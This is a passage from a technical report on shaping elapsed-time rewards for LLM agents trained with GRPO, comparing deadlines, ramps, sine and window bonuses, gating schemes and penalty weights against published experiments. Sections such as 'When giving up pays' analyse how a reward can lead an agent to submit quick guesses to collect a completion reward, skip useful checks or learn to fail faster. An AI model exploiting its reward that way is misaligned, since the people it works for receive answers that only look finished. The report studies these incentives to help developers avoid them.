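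The window falls much faster than the sine. Even with the widest early setting, an answer at half the limit gets 0.02, and one at a quarter gets almost nothing. Moving from 25 to 50 seconds therefore adds only about 0.02, so an agent that usually answers far too early gets little reward for moving towards the peak.

Both shapes penalise quick correct answers as well as quick wrong ones. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a reward that falls for any answer that exceeds the budget, but unused budget lowers the reward only if the answer is wrong. An agent is therefore penalised for giving up early but not for solving an easy task in a quarter of the time.

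### The shapes side by side

The table gives the value of each shape for a 100-second limit. The window has an early width of 0.25 and a late width of 0.10. For discounting, every step takes five seconds, and the value is the credit for an action t seconds before the milestone.

| Shape | 25 s | 50 s | 90 s | 100 s | 120 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear charge | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.90 | −1.00 | −1.20 |
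| Ramp from half the limit | 0 | 0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Discounting at 0.95 per step | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Hard deadline | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic term | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Sine bonus | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.00 | Whole reward lost |
| Window | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Only the differences within a row matter under GRPO. Suppose an agent has a correct answer after 50 seconds and is considering a 40-second check. At full weight, the check lowers the reward by 0.40 under the linear charge and by 0.80 under the ramp. It doesn't change the reward under a deadline or the hyperbolic term. It raises the reward by 0.28 under the sine and by 0.83 under the window, but waiting 40 seconds without checking would raise it by the same amounts.

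### Cliffs and noisy latency

Under a hard deadline of 100 seconds, a correct answer earns full reward at 100 seconds and nothing at 101. An agent that could control its finishing time exactly would work right up to the deadline, but a real agent doesn't have that control because tools and servers vary in speed.

Suppose delays vary, so the agent's finishing time has a standard deviation of 10 seconds around the planned time. Suppose also that its chance of a correct answer is 77% if it plans to finish at 70 seconds, and rises by three percentage points with every further 10 seconds of work. The table gives the average reward under three rules for late answers. In the last column, a late correct answer earns T/t.

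| Planned finish | Chance of a correct answer | Late answers score 0 | Late answers score −1 | Hyperbolic term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 s | 77% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 80 s | 80% | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 90 s | 83% | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 100 s | 86% | 0.43 | −0.07 | 0.83 |

The best of these plans leaves a margin of 20 seconds if late answers score 0, and 30 seconds if they score −1. The agent gives up time it could have used to check its work, even though the deadline doesn't penalise time within the limit. Under the hyperbolic term, the agent does best by planning for the full 100 seconds, but then it is late half the time. If users can still use an answer that arrives at 103 seconds, a hard deadline sacrifices accuracy needlessly, but if they can't, the agent is right to be cautious.

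When latency is more consistent, the agent needs a smaller margin, even if the reward stays the same. If the standard deviation fell to 2 seconds, an agent that planned for 95 seconds would be late less than 1% of the time.

The sine weakens the agent's incentive to run close to the time limit. Ma and colleagues chose it so that small differences in time near the limit would not cause large swings in reward. Going from 90 to 100 seconds adds 0.01, whereas a linear bonus would add 0.10. But the agent can still lose the whole reward by exceeding the limit.

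A gradual decline past the limit may also act like a hard deadline in training, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and so enlarges small differences, as it did for the rollout on the busy server. Suppose four correct rollouts do the same work and take 98, 99, 99 and 101 seconds. A hard deadline gives them 1, 1, 1 and 0, while the hyperbolic term gives them 1, 1, 1 and 0.99. GRPO computes the same advantages in both cases, so it penalises the late rollout equally. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, the late rollout's advantage is −0.75 with the deadline and −0.007 with the hyperbolic term, which is presumably the small penalty the developer intended.

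*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering* drops the division by the standard deviation and ignores overruns and underruns of up to 10% of the budget. This margin works best if the penalty beyond it starts small. With a hard deadline of 100 seconds, the margin only moves the cutoff to 110 seconds, and the agent can learn to plan for the new limit.

### How the shapes compared in training

The best evidence on shapes comes from Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, and on a simple grid game. Agents had a budget of steps, tokens or tool calls, and a message at every turn showed how much was left. They measured how often agents solved a task within budget, and how far each reward fell short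 of the best one at each budget.

| Reward | Average shortfall, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ramp that starts at the limit, plus a learned penalty for going over | 2.92 |
| Hard deadline, late answers score 0 | 3.33 |
| Linear charge from the first action | 3.75 |
| Hard deadline, late answers score −1 | 6.00 |
| Hard deadline, training rollouts cut off at the limit | 7.56 |
| Ramp that starts at the limit, alone | 14.01 |

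A plain deadline worked very well for such a simple rule. Agents that exceeded the budget usually did so only slightly, although the deadline gives them no incentive to limit an overrun. Letting training rollouts continue past the limit worked better than cutting them off. Lamb and colleagues point out that the late actions then stay in the training data, where the algorithm can discourage them, though generating them takes extra computing time.

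The ramp did badly on its own, probably because it penalised small overruns too lightly. The penalty rose from zero at the time limit to only 0.5 at twice the limit, so a correct answer that ran 20% over still scored 0.90, even though the success measure counted it as a failure. Where a ramp starts matters as much as its slope. The ramp in *MAGE*, for example, starts before the limit and reaches its full penalty there.

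Agents trained with a score of −1 for late answers generally stayed within the budget most reliably, but they solved fewer tasks within it than agents trained with a score of 0. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the stronger penalty may make agents hesitant near the limit, which would fit the wider margin in the example above. They did not test this directly.

The experiment also provides some evidence of real efficiency. Agents trained with a deadline or a gradual penalty past the limit made about 1.9 tool calls per step when the budget was 10 steps, compared with about 1.5 to 1.6 when the budget was 32. Agents trained only for success made about one call per step whatever the budget. All the agents had instructions to combine calls, so those trained with a deadline or penalty seem to have learned from the reward to follow the instructions when steps were scarce.

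None of these budgets was measured in seconds, and Lamb and colleagues leave latency to future work. Most of their comparisons use only one training run per reward, so the order of the top three could easily change. The gap between the top three and the ramp alone is less likely to be due to chance.

### Which shape suits which aim

A developer who wants lower average latency should start with a linear penalty, because it keeps rewarding time savings however fast the agent already is. For the same reason, it always gives the agent an incentive to skip checks. If the developer knows how long a careful run normally takes, a ramp is a reasonable compromise, because the penalty can start at that point and apply only to slower runs.

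If the time limit is strict, the best starting point is a hard deadline that scores late answers 0 but allows training rollouts to run past the limit. A score of −1 makes sense when a late answer does more harm than a wrong one. No reward that Lamb and colleagues tried kept every agent within its budget, so a product with a strict limit still needs software that stops the agent when time runs out.

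If the aim is full use of a fixed budget, a deadline may be enough, without a sine or window bonus. In the experiments of Lamb and colleagues, agents generally used more steps and tokens when the budget was larger, without any bonus for doing so, and greater use generally went with higher success. Under a deadline, how much of the budget the agent uses depends on the task reward, so the agent isn't rewarded for waiting. If it still stops too early, the sine is the safer addition, because a correct answer at half the limit keeps 71% of the bonus, compared with 2% under the window.

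## Combining the time term with correctness, format and completion rewards

Besides the time term, an agent's reward usually includes a task reward, a format reward and perhaps a completion reward. How the developer combines them determines whether a wrong answer can still earn reward for speed.

### Adding, gating and multiplying

The simplest method is to add the time term to everything else, so that every rollout gets it. Gating means paying the time term only when another condition holds, usually that the answer is correct. Multiplying means scaling the task reward by a factor that falls with time:

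adding: reward = task reward − w × t
gating: reward = task reward − w × t if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong
multiplying: reward = task reward × (1 − w × t)

Here t is the elapsed time and w is the penalty per second. When answers are either right or wrong, gating and multiplying give the same rewards. They differ when the task reward allows partial credit. Under multiplication, an answer that scores 0.5 loses half as much per second as one that scores 1.

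The table uses the four rollouts from the start of the report. A took 300 seconds and was correct. B (50 seconds) and C (250 seconds) were wrong but correctly formatted, and D (200 seconds) was wrong and incorrectly formatted. Correctness and correct formatting each earn 1 point. The bonus in the last row adds 0.001 points for every second left before a 400-second limit.

| Time term | A | B | C | D |
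|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Penalty of 0.001 per second, added | +1.33 | +0.22 | −0.07 | −1.48 |
| The same penalty, only if correct | +1.28 | +0.12 | +0.12 | −1.53 |
| Bonus for unused time, only if correct | +1.45 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −1.38 |

Gating removes B's advantage over C, because speed no longer raises the reward for a wrong answer. But both wrong answers still have positive advantages, because the penalty applies only to the correct rollout and pulls the group mean below the reward for a correctly formatted wrong answer. The problem gets worse with longer tasks. At a penalty of 0.001 per second, a correct rollout that takes more than 1,000 seconds scores lower than a wrong one with the same format.

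A gated bonus avoids both problems as long as it never falls below zero. A time penalty and a bonus for unused time differ only by a constant, so they are equivalent under GRPO without gating, as noted earlier. Gating gives that constant only to correct rollouts, so the choice matters.

Even when the time term is gated on correctness, an agent can still get a higher average reward by skipping a useful check. Suppose an agent has an answer after 100 seconds that is 80% likely to be right, and a 60-second check would raise that to 85%. With the gated penalty, the average reward is 0.720 without the check and 0.714 with it, so the agent does better to skip it. With the gated bonus, the figures are 1.040 and 1.054, so the agent does better to check. The bonus favours checking because it makes a correct answer worth more relative to each second saved. If the developer doubled the bonus to 0.002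 per unused second, the agent would again do better to skip the check, with an average reward of 1.280 instead of 1.258.

A reward of zero for wrong answers also doesn't guarantee that correctness comes first. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) trains a model to write fast programs for graphics processors. A correct program's reward is its speedup, the baseline time divided by its own time, and an incorrect program gets zero. If a design is ten times as fast as the baseline but works only 20% of the time, its average reward is 2, twice that of a reliable program at baseline speed. A cap on the speedup would limit how much correctness the model could give up and still raise its average reward.

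Developers can also make the penalty depend on when the agent spends its time. *APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) penalises only the text that a reasoning model writes after it first reaches its final answer, which is mostly rechecking. On a set of mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's first answer matched its final one about 96% of the time, so rechecking rarely changed the answer. But these models were rereading their own reasoning. An agent that runs tests on finished code gets new information, and this kind of penalty would also apply to that testing.

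### Evidence from the speed of generated programs

The clearest comparison of these methods comes from work on code generation, where the reward depends on how fast the finished program runs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on competitive-programming problems and scored each program's speed against human solutions to the same problem. The table shows the share of single attempts that were correct, and the share that were also in the faster half of the human ranking.

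| Reward | Correct | Correct and fast |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% |
| Correctness only, improved tests | 46.9% | 20.6% |
| One reward for being both correct and fast | 46.2% | 31.3% |
| Reward for correctness, with more if also fast | 47.6% | 29.8% |
| The same, with extra reward that rises smoothly with speed | 47.6% | 24.3% |
| Correctness and speed added | 35.8% | 25.4% |
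| Speed only | 0% | 0% |

Adding the correctness and speed rewards together lowered correctness by 11 percentage points compared with training for correctness on the improved tests. Chambon and colleagues attribute the drop to fast but wrong programs still earning partial reward. The two methods that required correctness first kept correctness roughly unchanged and produced more fast programs than adding the rewards did. Rewarding speed alone left the model unable to solve the problems.

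A smooth speed reward did worse than a simple threshold, probably because timing noise affected it more. When Chambon and colleagues reran unchanged programs on the training machines, the programs' positions in the human ranking moved by 41 percentage points on average, so the team timed programs on a separate, isolated cluster. Restricting the speed reward to correct programs was not enough by itself. A cruder reward, which scored correct programs in proportion to their raw speed, lowered correctness from 46.9% to 43.1% and barely raised the share of fast programs.

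*Making Execution Time a Trainable Reward for Code Generation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports a similar experiment that checks a program's correctness first and only then compares its run time with those of human solutions. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of attempts that were correct and met a strict speed standard rose from 18.1% to 27.7%, and the model kept most of its score for correctness alone.

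Both experiments reward the agent for writing a fast program, not for finishing quickly. A model can think for ten minutes about a program that runs in a tenth of a second without being penalised for the thinking time. Chambon and colleagues saw no particular difference in reasoning length between training for speed and training for correctness. Their results are good evidence against simply adding a speed reward to a correctness reward, but they provide no evidence on whether an agent under time pressure would skip checks.

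Work on response length is somewhat closer to penalising time, since a model can shorten its answer by thinking less. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. When the two rewards were added together, the model learned the easier length rule first, and correctness dipped. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers to AIME problems exceeded the limit. They clearly exceeded it more often only when the weight was lowered to 0.25.

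Giving the length reward only for correct answers had a much larger effect. Under GRPO, the share of AIME answers over the limit rose from 2.1% to 29.2%, and accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, recovering only part of the drop from the 55.4% the model scored before training. The weight also became usable, because lowering it now steadily produced more long answers, as expected.

### Timely-RL's reward

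Timely-RL, the method of Ma and colleagues, combines a deadline, a completion reward and a gated utilisation bonus:

reward = 0 if the agent is late
reward = c if it is on time but wrong
reward = c + task reward + λ × utilisation bonus if it is on time and correct

Here c is a fixed reward for correct format and timely completion, and the bonus follows the sine curve described earlier. For reasoning questions, Ma and colleagues set c to 0.1, the task reward to 0.5 and λ to 0.4. A wrong answer given on time earns 0.1, and a correct one earns between 0.6 and 1.0, depending on how much of the allowed time the model used.

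The bonus is nearly as large as the task reward. An agent that found the correct answer after a quarter of its time would earn 0.75 by submitting at once and almost 1.0 by waiting until just before the deadline. The trained model didn't always wait. In one published example, it had 5.31 seconds to find the height of a cylinder, checked the timer twice and answered correctly after 1.36 seconds, earning about 0.24 less than it could have by waiting.

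The gate is weaker on tasks with partial credit, because it opens for any task reward above zero. On machine-learning tasks, the task reward is half the accuracy of the agent's program, and almost any program that runs scores above zero. In text games, it is the cube root of the share of available points, so 10% of the points earns a reward of 0.46. In *Detective*, the opening text awards 10 of 360 points before the player moves. If training counted those points, an agent could earn the utilisation bonus there by doing nothing until just before the deadline. Developers using such tasks should set a minimum score for the bonus, which the general gating formula of Liu and colleagues allows.

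### When giving up pays

The completion reward also gives an agent a reason to quickly submit any answer in the right form, since this guarantees c, whereas the agent may run late and get nothing if it tries to solve the task.

Assume a completion reward of 0.1, a task reward of 1 and a bonus weight of 0.2. Let p be the chance that an honest attempt is right if it finishes on time, and L the chance that it runs late. If the attempt uses nearly all the time, so that the bonus is close to its maximum, its average reward is

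(1 − L) × (0.1 + 1.2p)

When p is 5%, this equals 0.16 × (1 − L). A quick wrong answer earns 0.1, which is higher when L exceeds 37.5%. The table gives the break-even value of L for other values of p, and for the constants in Timely-RL.

| Chance of being right if on time | Giving up pays if the risk of lateness exceeds (assumed values) | The same, with Timely-RL's constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.7% | 8.3% |
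| 5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| 10% | 54.5% | 47.4% |
| 20% | 70.6% | 64.3% |
| 50% | 85.7% | 81.8% |

Giving up is therefore attractive mainly on tasks the agent rarely solves, which are also the tasks where it has the most to learn.

The calculation assumes that a quick answer is always wrong, but on a four-option multiple-choice test such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a guess is right 25% of the time. With Timely-RL's constants, a guess made after a tenth of the allowed time earns an average reward of 0.24. That is more than a genuine attempt with a 50% chance of success earns on average if the attempt has more than a 56% chance of finishing late.

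An agent that can control when it finishes is better off working until shortly before the deadline and then submitting whatever it has than giving up early. This secures the completion reward and keeps some chance of a correct answer. Giving up early makes sense only when the agent can't control the risk of finishing late, for example because its next tool call could take one minute or twenty.

GRPO can strengthen the effect of the completion reward because it compares rollouts within a group. Timely-RL uses groups of eight. If an honest attempt has a 30% chance of being late and, when on time, a 5% chance of being correct, about three quarters of groups contain no correct answer on time. If such a group has five on-time rollouts and three late ones, standard GRPO gives the on-time rollouts advantages of +0.77 and the late ones −1.29. These figures would be the same if the completion reward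 were 0.001 instead of 0.1. The update therefore favours finishing, whether the agent worked hard or guessed.

Without a completion reward, giving up would earn nothing, so an honest attempt would always be at least as good. But the agent would then learn nothing about finishing on time from groups without a correct answer. Ma and colleagues did not test their method without the completion reward or report how often the trained model gave up.

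### What Timely-RL changed

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in two stages. In the first, a cold start, the model learned to imitate game transcripts, data-science examples and about a million solutions written by a much larger model with a timer. In the second, they used reinforcement learning with the reward above. During training, they scaled the reported generation times and added noise to the timer so that the model would learn to cope with faster and slower hardware.

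They then gave the model reasoning questions with time limits of 0.75, 1, 2 and 3 times what each question had taken without a limit, and counted late answers as wrong. The table shows the results for the tightest limit. The last column is accuracy divided by the on-time rate.

| Questions and model | On-time rate | Accuracy | Accuracy among on-time answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, Qwen3-8B | 30.0% | 26.7% | 88.9% |
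| AIME, after Timely-RL | 53.3% | 33.3% | 62.5% |
| GPQA, Qwen3-8B | 36.0% | 20.0% | 55.6% |
| GPQA, after Timely-RL | 52.0% | 36.0% | 69.2% |
| MATH, Qwen3-8B | 48.0% | 42.0% | 87.5% |
| MATH, after Timely-RL | 56.0% | 52.0% | 92.9% |

On AIME, the trained model finished far more often and solved slightly more problems, but its on-time answers were less often correct. A selection effect could explain this drop without any trade of accuracy for speed. Attempts that go well tend to end sooner than attempts that get stuck, so the original model's few on-time answers were probably its best attempts, while many of its weaker ones ran late and were excluded from the last column. The trained model submitted more of those weaker attempts in time. The correct ones raised overall accuracy, and the wrong ones did not lower it because they would have counted as wrong anyway.

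The AIME counts are also very small. The percentages are consistent with a set of 30 problems, of which the original model finished 9 on time and got 8 of those right, while the trained model finished 16 on time and got 10 right. If both models' on-time answers were equally reliable, a gap at least this large in this direction would still arise by chance about one time in six. On GPQA and MATH, the share of on-time answers that were correct rose. The drop on AIME is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, though it would still matter to a user who had learned to trust any answer that arrived on time.

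Another weakness of the comparison is that Ma and colleagues define the limit as a multiple of a model's own unrestricted time. If they timed each model separately, the two models had different limits in seconds.

Their ablation shows that much of the improvement came before reinforcement learning. It gives the on-time rate at the same tight limit after each kind of training:

| Training | AIME | GPQA | MATH |
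|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-8B) | 30.0% | 36.0% | 48.0% |
| Cold start only | 46.7% | 48.0% | 56.0% |
| Cold start, then GRPO without time constraints | 33.3% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| Cold start, then Timely-RL | 53.3% | 52.0% | 56.0% |

Timely-RL improved punctuality over the cold start by two problems on AIME and four percentage points on GPQA, but not on MATH. It may have mattered more for preventing a loss, since reinforcement learning for correctness alone undid most of the cold start's benefit on AIME and all of it on MATH. The ablation gives no accuracy figures, so it doesn't show how the extra punctuality affected accuracy.

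Ma and colleagues also compared the sine with two other utilisation bonuses. Averaged over all time limits, accuracy on AIME was 42.5% with the sine, 35.9% with a linear bonus and 28.4% with a stepped bonus. The step formula, as printed, drops from 0.75 to 0.1 in the last quarter of the allowed time. This may be a misprint, but if training used that value, the bonus discouraged the agent from using its full time, and the comparison was unfair. Every version included a utilisation bonus, so the deadline and completion reward might have worked as well without one. That would be consistent with the good results Lamb and colleagues got with a plain deadline.

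The gains on other tasks were larger but harder to interpret. Accuracy at identifying plant species from leaf measurements rose from 32.0% to 93.9%, but Ma and colleagues appear to have trained the model on the same four machine-learning tasks they tested it on, using accuracy on the test data as the reward. Their 16 training games also include all four test games.

The machine-learning prompt also included an instruction to avoid cross-validation. This is a slow check in which a programmer repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, to estimate how well it will do on new data. Because of this instruction, these experiments can't show whether the reward taught agents to skip the check. Skipping it also did little harm here, because the tool that ran the code reported the final accuracy, a score that an agent working on a real problem wouldn't have.

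### How group normalisation cancels the weight

Developers often keep the time penalty small so that it acts as a tie-breaker between equally good answers. Under GRPO, the size of the penalty makes no difference in a group of ties. Suppose every rollout in a group earns the same reward R before a penalty of w per second. The mean reward is R − w × (mean time), and the standard deviation is w × (standard deviation of the times), so

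advantage = −w × (time − mean time) / (w × standard deviation of times)
= (mean time − time) / standard deviation of times

The weight w appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage, so it cancels. If four correct rollouts take 20, 40, 60 and 80 seconds, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation is about 22.4. The advantages are therefore +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the penalty is 0.01 per second or a millionth of that. The same happens when all four answers are wrong, if the penalty applies to wrong answers too.

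| Group | 20 s | 40 s | 60 s | 80 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct, any weight | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| All wrong, penalty ungated, any weight | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| All wrong, penalty gated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two fastest wrong, ungated, 0.001 per second | −0.98 | −1.02 | +1.02 | +0.98 |
| Two fastest wrong, ungated, 0.01 per second | −0.63 | −1.26 | +1.26 | +0.63 |

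When a group contains both right and wrong answers, a small time penalty has little effect because the difference in correctness dominates the standard deviation. When all the answers are wrong, an ungated penalty trains the agent to fail faster. Lowering the penalty's weight doesn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation scales the time differences back up. Gating the penalty so that it applies only to correct answers does help, because time no longer affects the rewards for wrong ones. But when all the answers are correct, the gated penalty applies to every rollout, and the update discourages the slowest most strongly, even if it was the only one to run the tests.

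The cancellation also means that, as the agent improves, a growing share of updates depends on time alone, even if the reward function stays the same. If the agent solves each task 70% of the time, about 6% of groups of eight are entirely correct. At 90%, about 43% are.

The weight λ on a utilisation bonus cancels in the same way, but the bonus favours using more of the time limit. With a limit of 100 seconds, Timely-RL's bonus would give the four correct rollouts advantages of −1.46, −0.32, +0.60 and +1.18 for any λ, so the update discourages the fastest correct answer.

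The algebra leaves out a small constant that most software adds to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The weight therefore cancels only when the spread it creates is much larger than that constant, which is nearly always the case in practice.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with a bonus for short correct answers and a length term of varying weight for wrong ones. Even with a weight of 0.01, a thirtieth of the weight on correct answers, accuracy fell from 88.8% before training to 65.8%, and the average response shrank from 5,553 tokens to 901. All three runs with a length term on wrong answers collapsed in this way. Of two runs without it, one ended at 84.4% and the other collapsed to 59.6%.

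Three collapses out of three against one out of two could easily be luck, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause. The reward formula, as printed, also penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, which is the opposite of what Lee and colleagues' explanation assumes. If the code followed the formula, the term worked against the collapse, and runs with larger weights did collapse later. In a group of 16, no advantage can exceed about 3.9, even when the lengths are nearly equal, because the differences from the mean and the standard deviation shrink together. Lee and colleagues are therefore wrong to argue that advantages can grow without limit in that case. The run that collapsed without any length term on wrong answers is the more useful warning, because it shows that gating alone did not make training safe.

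### Keeping the weight meaningful

One remedy is to limit the weight so that correct rollouts never get negative advantages. *SmartThinker* (2026) does this for a gated length penalty. Its limit, restated for seconds, is

w ≤ share of wrong answers / (longest correct time − total correct time / group size)

If the rollouts of 20, 40 and 60 seconds are correct and the 80-second one is wrong, the limit is 0.25 / (60 − 30), or about 0.008 per second. If all four are correct, the limit is zero, so no positive weight can protect a slow correct rollout. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) uses a looser rule, which protects only a top-scoring answer of average length, and acknowledges that even this rule can fail when every answer earns the maximum.

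*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a milder distortion that occurs with a gated penalty when a group contains both correct and wrong answers. Wrong answers count as zero seconds in the group mean. If two rollouts in a group of four are correct and take 60 and 80 seconds, the baseline is 35 seconds instead of the 70 they average, so both look slow. With a penalty of 0.001 per second, this subtracts only 0.035 from an advantage of about 0.5 before normalisation, so the distortion matters mainly when the penalty weight is large.

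Another remedy is to drop groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. Chang and colleagues favour DAPO, a variant of GRPO that does this, for training with length penalties. The filter has to use correctness alone, because the time penalty makes the total rewards within these groups differ, and a filter based on identical totals would miss them. But dropping groups in which every answer is right means the agent learns nothing about speed from tasks it always solves, which are often the safest place to save time.

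Liu and colleagues instead normalise each reward separately within the group before weighting and adding them. The weight no longer cancels within an all-correct group, so a developer can make time count for less than correctness. With this method and the gated length reward, their model reached 57.7% on AIME, compared with 53.3% under GRPO, and fewer of its answers exceeded the length limit. However, the method still ignores the size of differences in elapsed time. Rollouts of 49, 50, 50 and 51 seconds produce advantages about as large as rollouts of 20, 40, 60 and 80 seconds, even though a one-second difference may be just server noise.

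The most direct fix is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Chambon and colleagues trained their models this way, partly so that a single timing fluctuation would not dominate an update. However, when Liu and colleagues tried it on a tool-calling task with correctness and format rewards, a 1.5-billion-parameter model never learned the required format. Leaving out the division does let the size of the penalty control the time pressure again, so halving one halves the other. With a penalty of 0.001 per second, the four correct rollouts get advantages of +0.03, +0.01, −0.01 and −0.03, while the gap between a right and a wrong answer stays close to 1.

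## Setting the weight: how much accuracy a second may cost

Once the size of the time penalty affects training, the developer has to decide how much accuracy a second is worth. If a correct answer earns 1 point and the penalty is 0.001 per second, taking ten seconds longer reduces the average reward as much as losing one percentage point of accuracy. Few developers would choose that trade-off without knowing what their agent does with ten seconds.

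### The stopping rule

Let p(t) be the chance that the answer is correct if the agent stops after t seconds, and let w be the penalty per second. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so

average reward = p(t) − w × t

Working one second longer adds whatever that second adds to p and subtracts w. The agent should therefore continue while

gain in accuracy per second > w

and stop when the two are equal. The idea is much older than language models. *Learning to select computations* (2017) credits Russell and Wefald, who wrote in 1991, with a general version: the value of a computation is the improvement it should bring to the decision, minus its cost, and an agent should act once no computation has positive value.

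A check usually pays off only when it finishes, so it makes more sense to judge the whole check than each second of it. The highest penalty at which a check is still worthwhile is

threshold = gain in accuracy × (reward if right − reward if wrong) / duration of the check

Suppose a 40-second check raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, the best policy drops the check once the time penalty exceeds 0.06 / 40, or 0.0015 per second. If a wrong answer scores −5 instead, the gap between right and wrong is 6 points and the threshold rises to 0.009. A penalty of 0.003 per second would therefore remove the check under the first task reward but not the second. Anyone who copies a penalty weight from another project needs to copy its task reward too.

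For the linear penalty −t/T with a 100-second limit, the threshold of 0.0015 per second corresponds to a weight of 0.15. Applying the penalty only to correct answers (a gated penalty) hardly changes the threshold, which is 0.00149 per second if the agent needs 100 seconds to reach its first answer.

How much accuracy a larger penalty costs depends on how quickly extra time stops helping. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, worked this out for a program whose result improves quickly at first and then ever more slowly:

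quality after t seconds = 1 − e^(−kt)

where k sets the speed of improvement. The gain per second is k × e^(−kt), which equals the penalty w when

t = ln(k / w) / k

With k at 0.1 and a penalty of 0.04 per second, the best stopping time is 9.16 seconds. Doubling the penalty reduces that time to 2.23 seconds. The table includes these two penalties and some smaller ones.

| Penalty per second | Best stopping time | Quality of the result |
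|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 46.1 s | 0.99 |
| 0.002 | 39.1 s | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 23.0 s | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 s | 0.80 |
| 0.04 | 9.2 s | 0.60 |
| 0.08 | 2.2 s | 0.20 |

Each doubling of the penalty saves 6.9 seconds, but the resulting loss of quality also doubles each time. The first doubling in the table lowers quality by one percentage point, and the last lowers it by 40. At a penalty of 0.1 or more, the program's best option is not to start. Real agents won't follow this curve exactly, but it is a good reason to begin with a small penalty and raise it in steps.

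Horvitz and Breese caution that the simple rule finds the best stopping time only if each further second helps less than the one before. Otherwise, the gain can equal the cost at several points, and the developer has to compare them. Running a test suite doesn't meet this condition, because the agent learns nothing for 290 seconds and then a great deal at once.

Judging checks one at a time can also make an agent stop too early. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) studied a rule that assumes at most one more computation and stops if that computation isn't worth the time. The rule tends to stop too early because changing a decision often takes more than one new result. Suppose an agent has an answer from one source, and it would take two more sources that disagree to overturn it. Each lookup takes 20 seconds, and both together raise accuracy by 0.06. At 0.001 per second,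 the penalty for both is 0.04, so they are worth doing. The first lookup alone has a penalty of 0.02 and changes nothing, so the one-step rule stops before doing either. Developers should therefore measure the value of checks in the combinations the agent uses.

Hay and colleagues also prove that, under the best policy, the average penalty for further work never exceeds the value of perfect information. If an agent's answer is right 80% of the time, perfect information can raise its accuracy by at most 0.20. With a penalty of 0.001 per second, the best policy therefore works for at most 200 more seconds on average. An agent that averages 400 more seconds has not yet learned the best policy for that reward.

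### Measuring what a check is worth

To use the threshold, a developer needs to know how accuracy changes as the agent does more checking. *When Should Agents Check External State?* (2026) reports such measurements for agents that must decide when to query the outside world. On one benchmark, PM-Bench, the agents' average work quality was 0.760 with about 31 queries, 0.802 with 63, 0.811 with 91 and still 0.811 with 116.

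Going from 31 to 63 queries raised quality by 0.0013 per added query, the next step raised it by 0.0003, and the last step didn't raise it at all. The time penalty these gains would justify depends on how long a query takes. If each query took one second, a penalty of 0.001 per second would favour 63 queries over the other three settings, but if each took five seconds, the same penalty would favour 31 and the agent would lose four points of quality.

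The gain from a check is also hard to measure precisely. Suppose a team runs 500 tasks without the 40-second check and another 500 with it, and finds accuracies of 0.80 and 0.86. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 4.6 percentage points, so the threshold could be from 0.0003 to 0.0027 per second. Recording the agent's answer just before and after the check in the same 500 rollouts gives a more precise estimate. If the check corrects 7% of answers and introduces errors in 1%, the margin shrinks to about 2.4 points and the range to between 0.0009 and 0.0021. A cautious developer would set the penalty below the lower end of that range.

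An average also hides differences between tasks. The check might add 15 points on hard tasks and almost nothing on easy ones. With a single penalty, the agent has to be able to tell which tasks are hard in order to save the check for them. This is the argument for penalties that depend on difficulty.

*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) is a rare published example of calibrating an elapsed-time penalty before training. The team timed 100 attempts by the agent on the same kind of hardware, and under the same load, as in training. Of these, 74 succeeded, and 99% of the successes had a measured time of 272 seconds or less. The team set the time bonus to run out at about twice that, 540 seconds, and gave it a weight of 0.1. It also capped the time counted for any one call, at 20 seconds for the model and 65 for a tool, so that a single stalled call couldn't dominate the total. The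 caps affected fewer than 1% of calls in the successful attempts.

If the bonus falls linearly to zero, it amounts to a gentle penalty of about 0.0002 per second. With 1 point for success, a 40-second check would have to raise the success rate by only 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile. The calibration keeps ordinary successful attempts within the range where the bonus responds to time, and only 0.38% of training rollouts went beyond it. But the calibration is based on how long attempts take and doesn't measure how much accuracy the agent gains from that time, so it can't show whether the weight of 0.1 is right.

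### What happens as developers raise the weight

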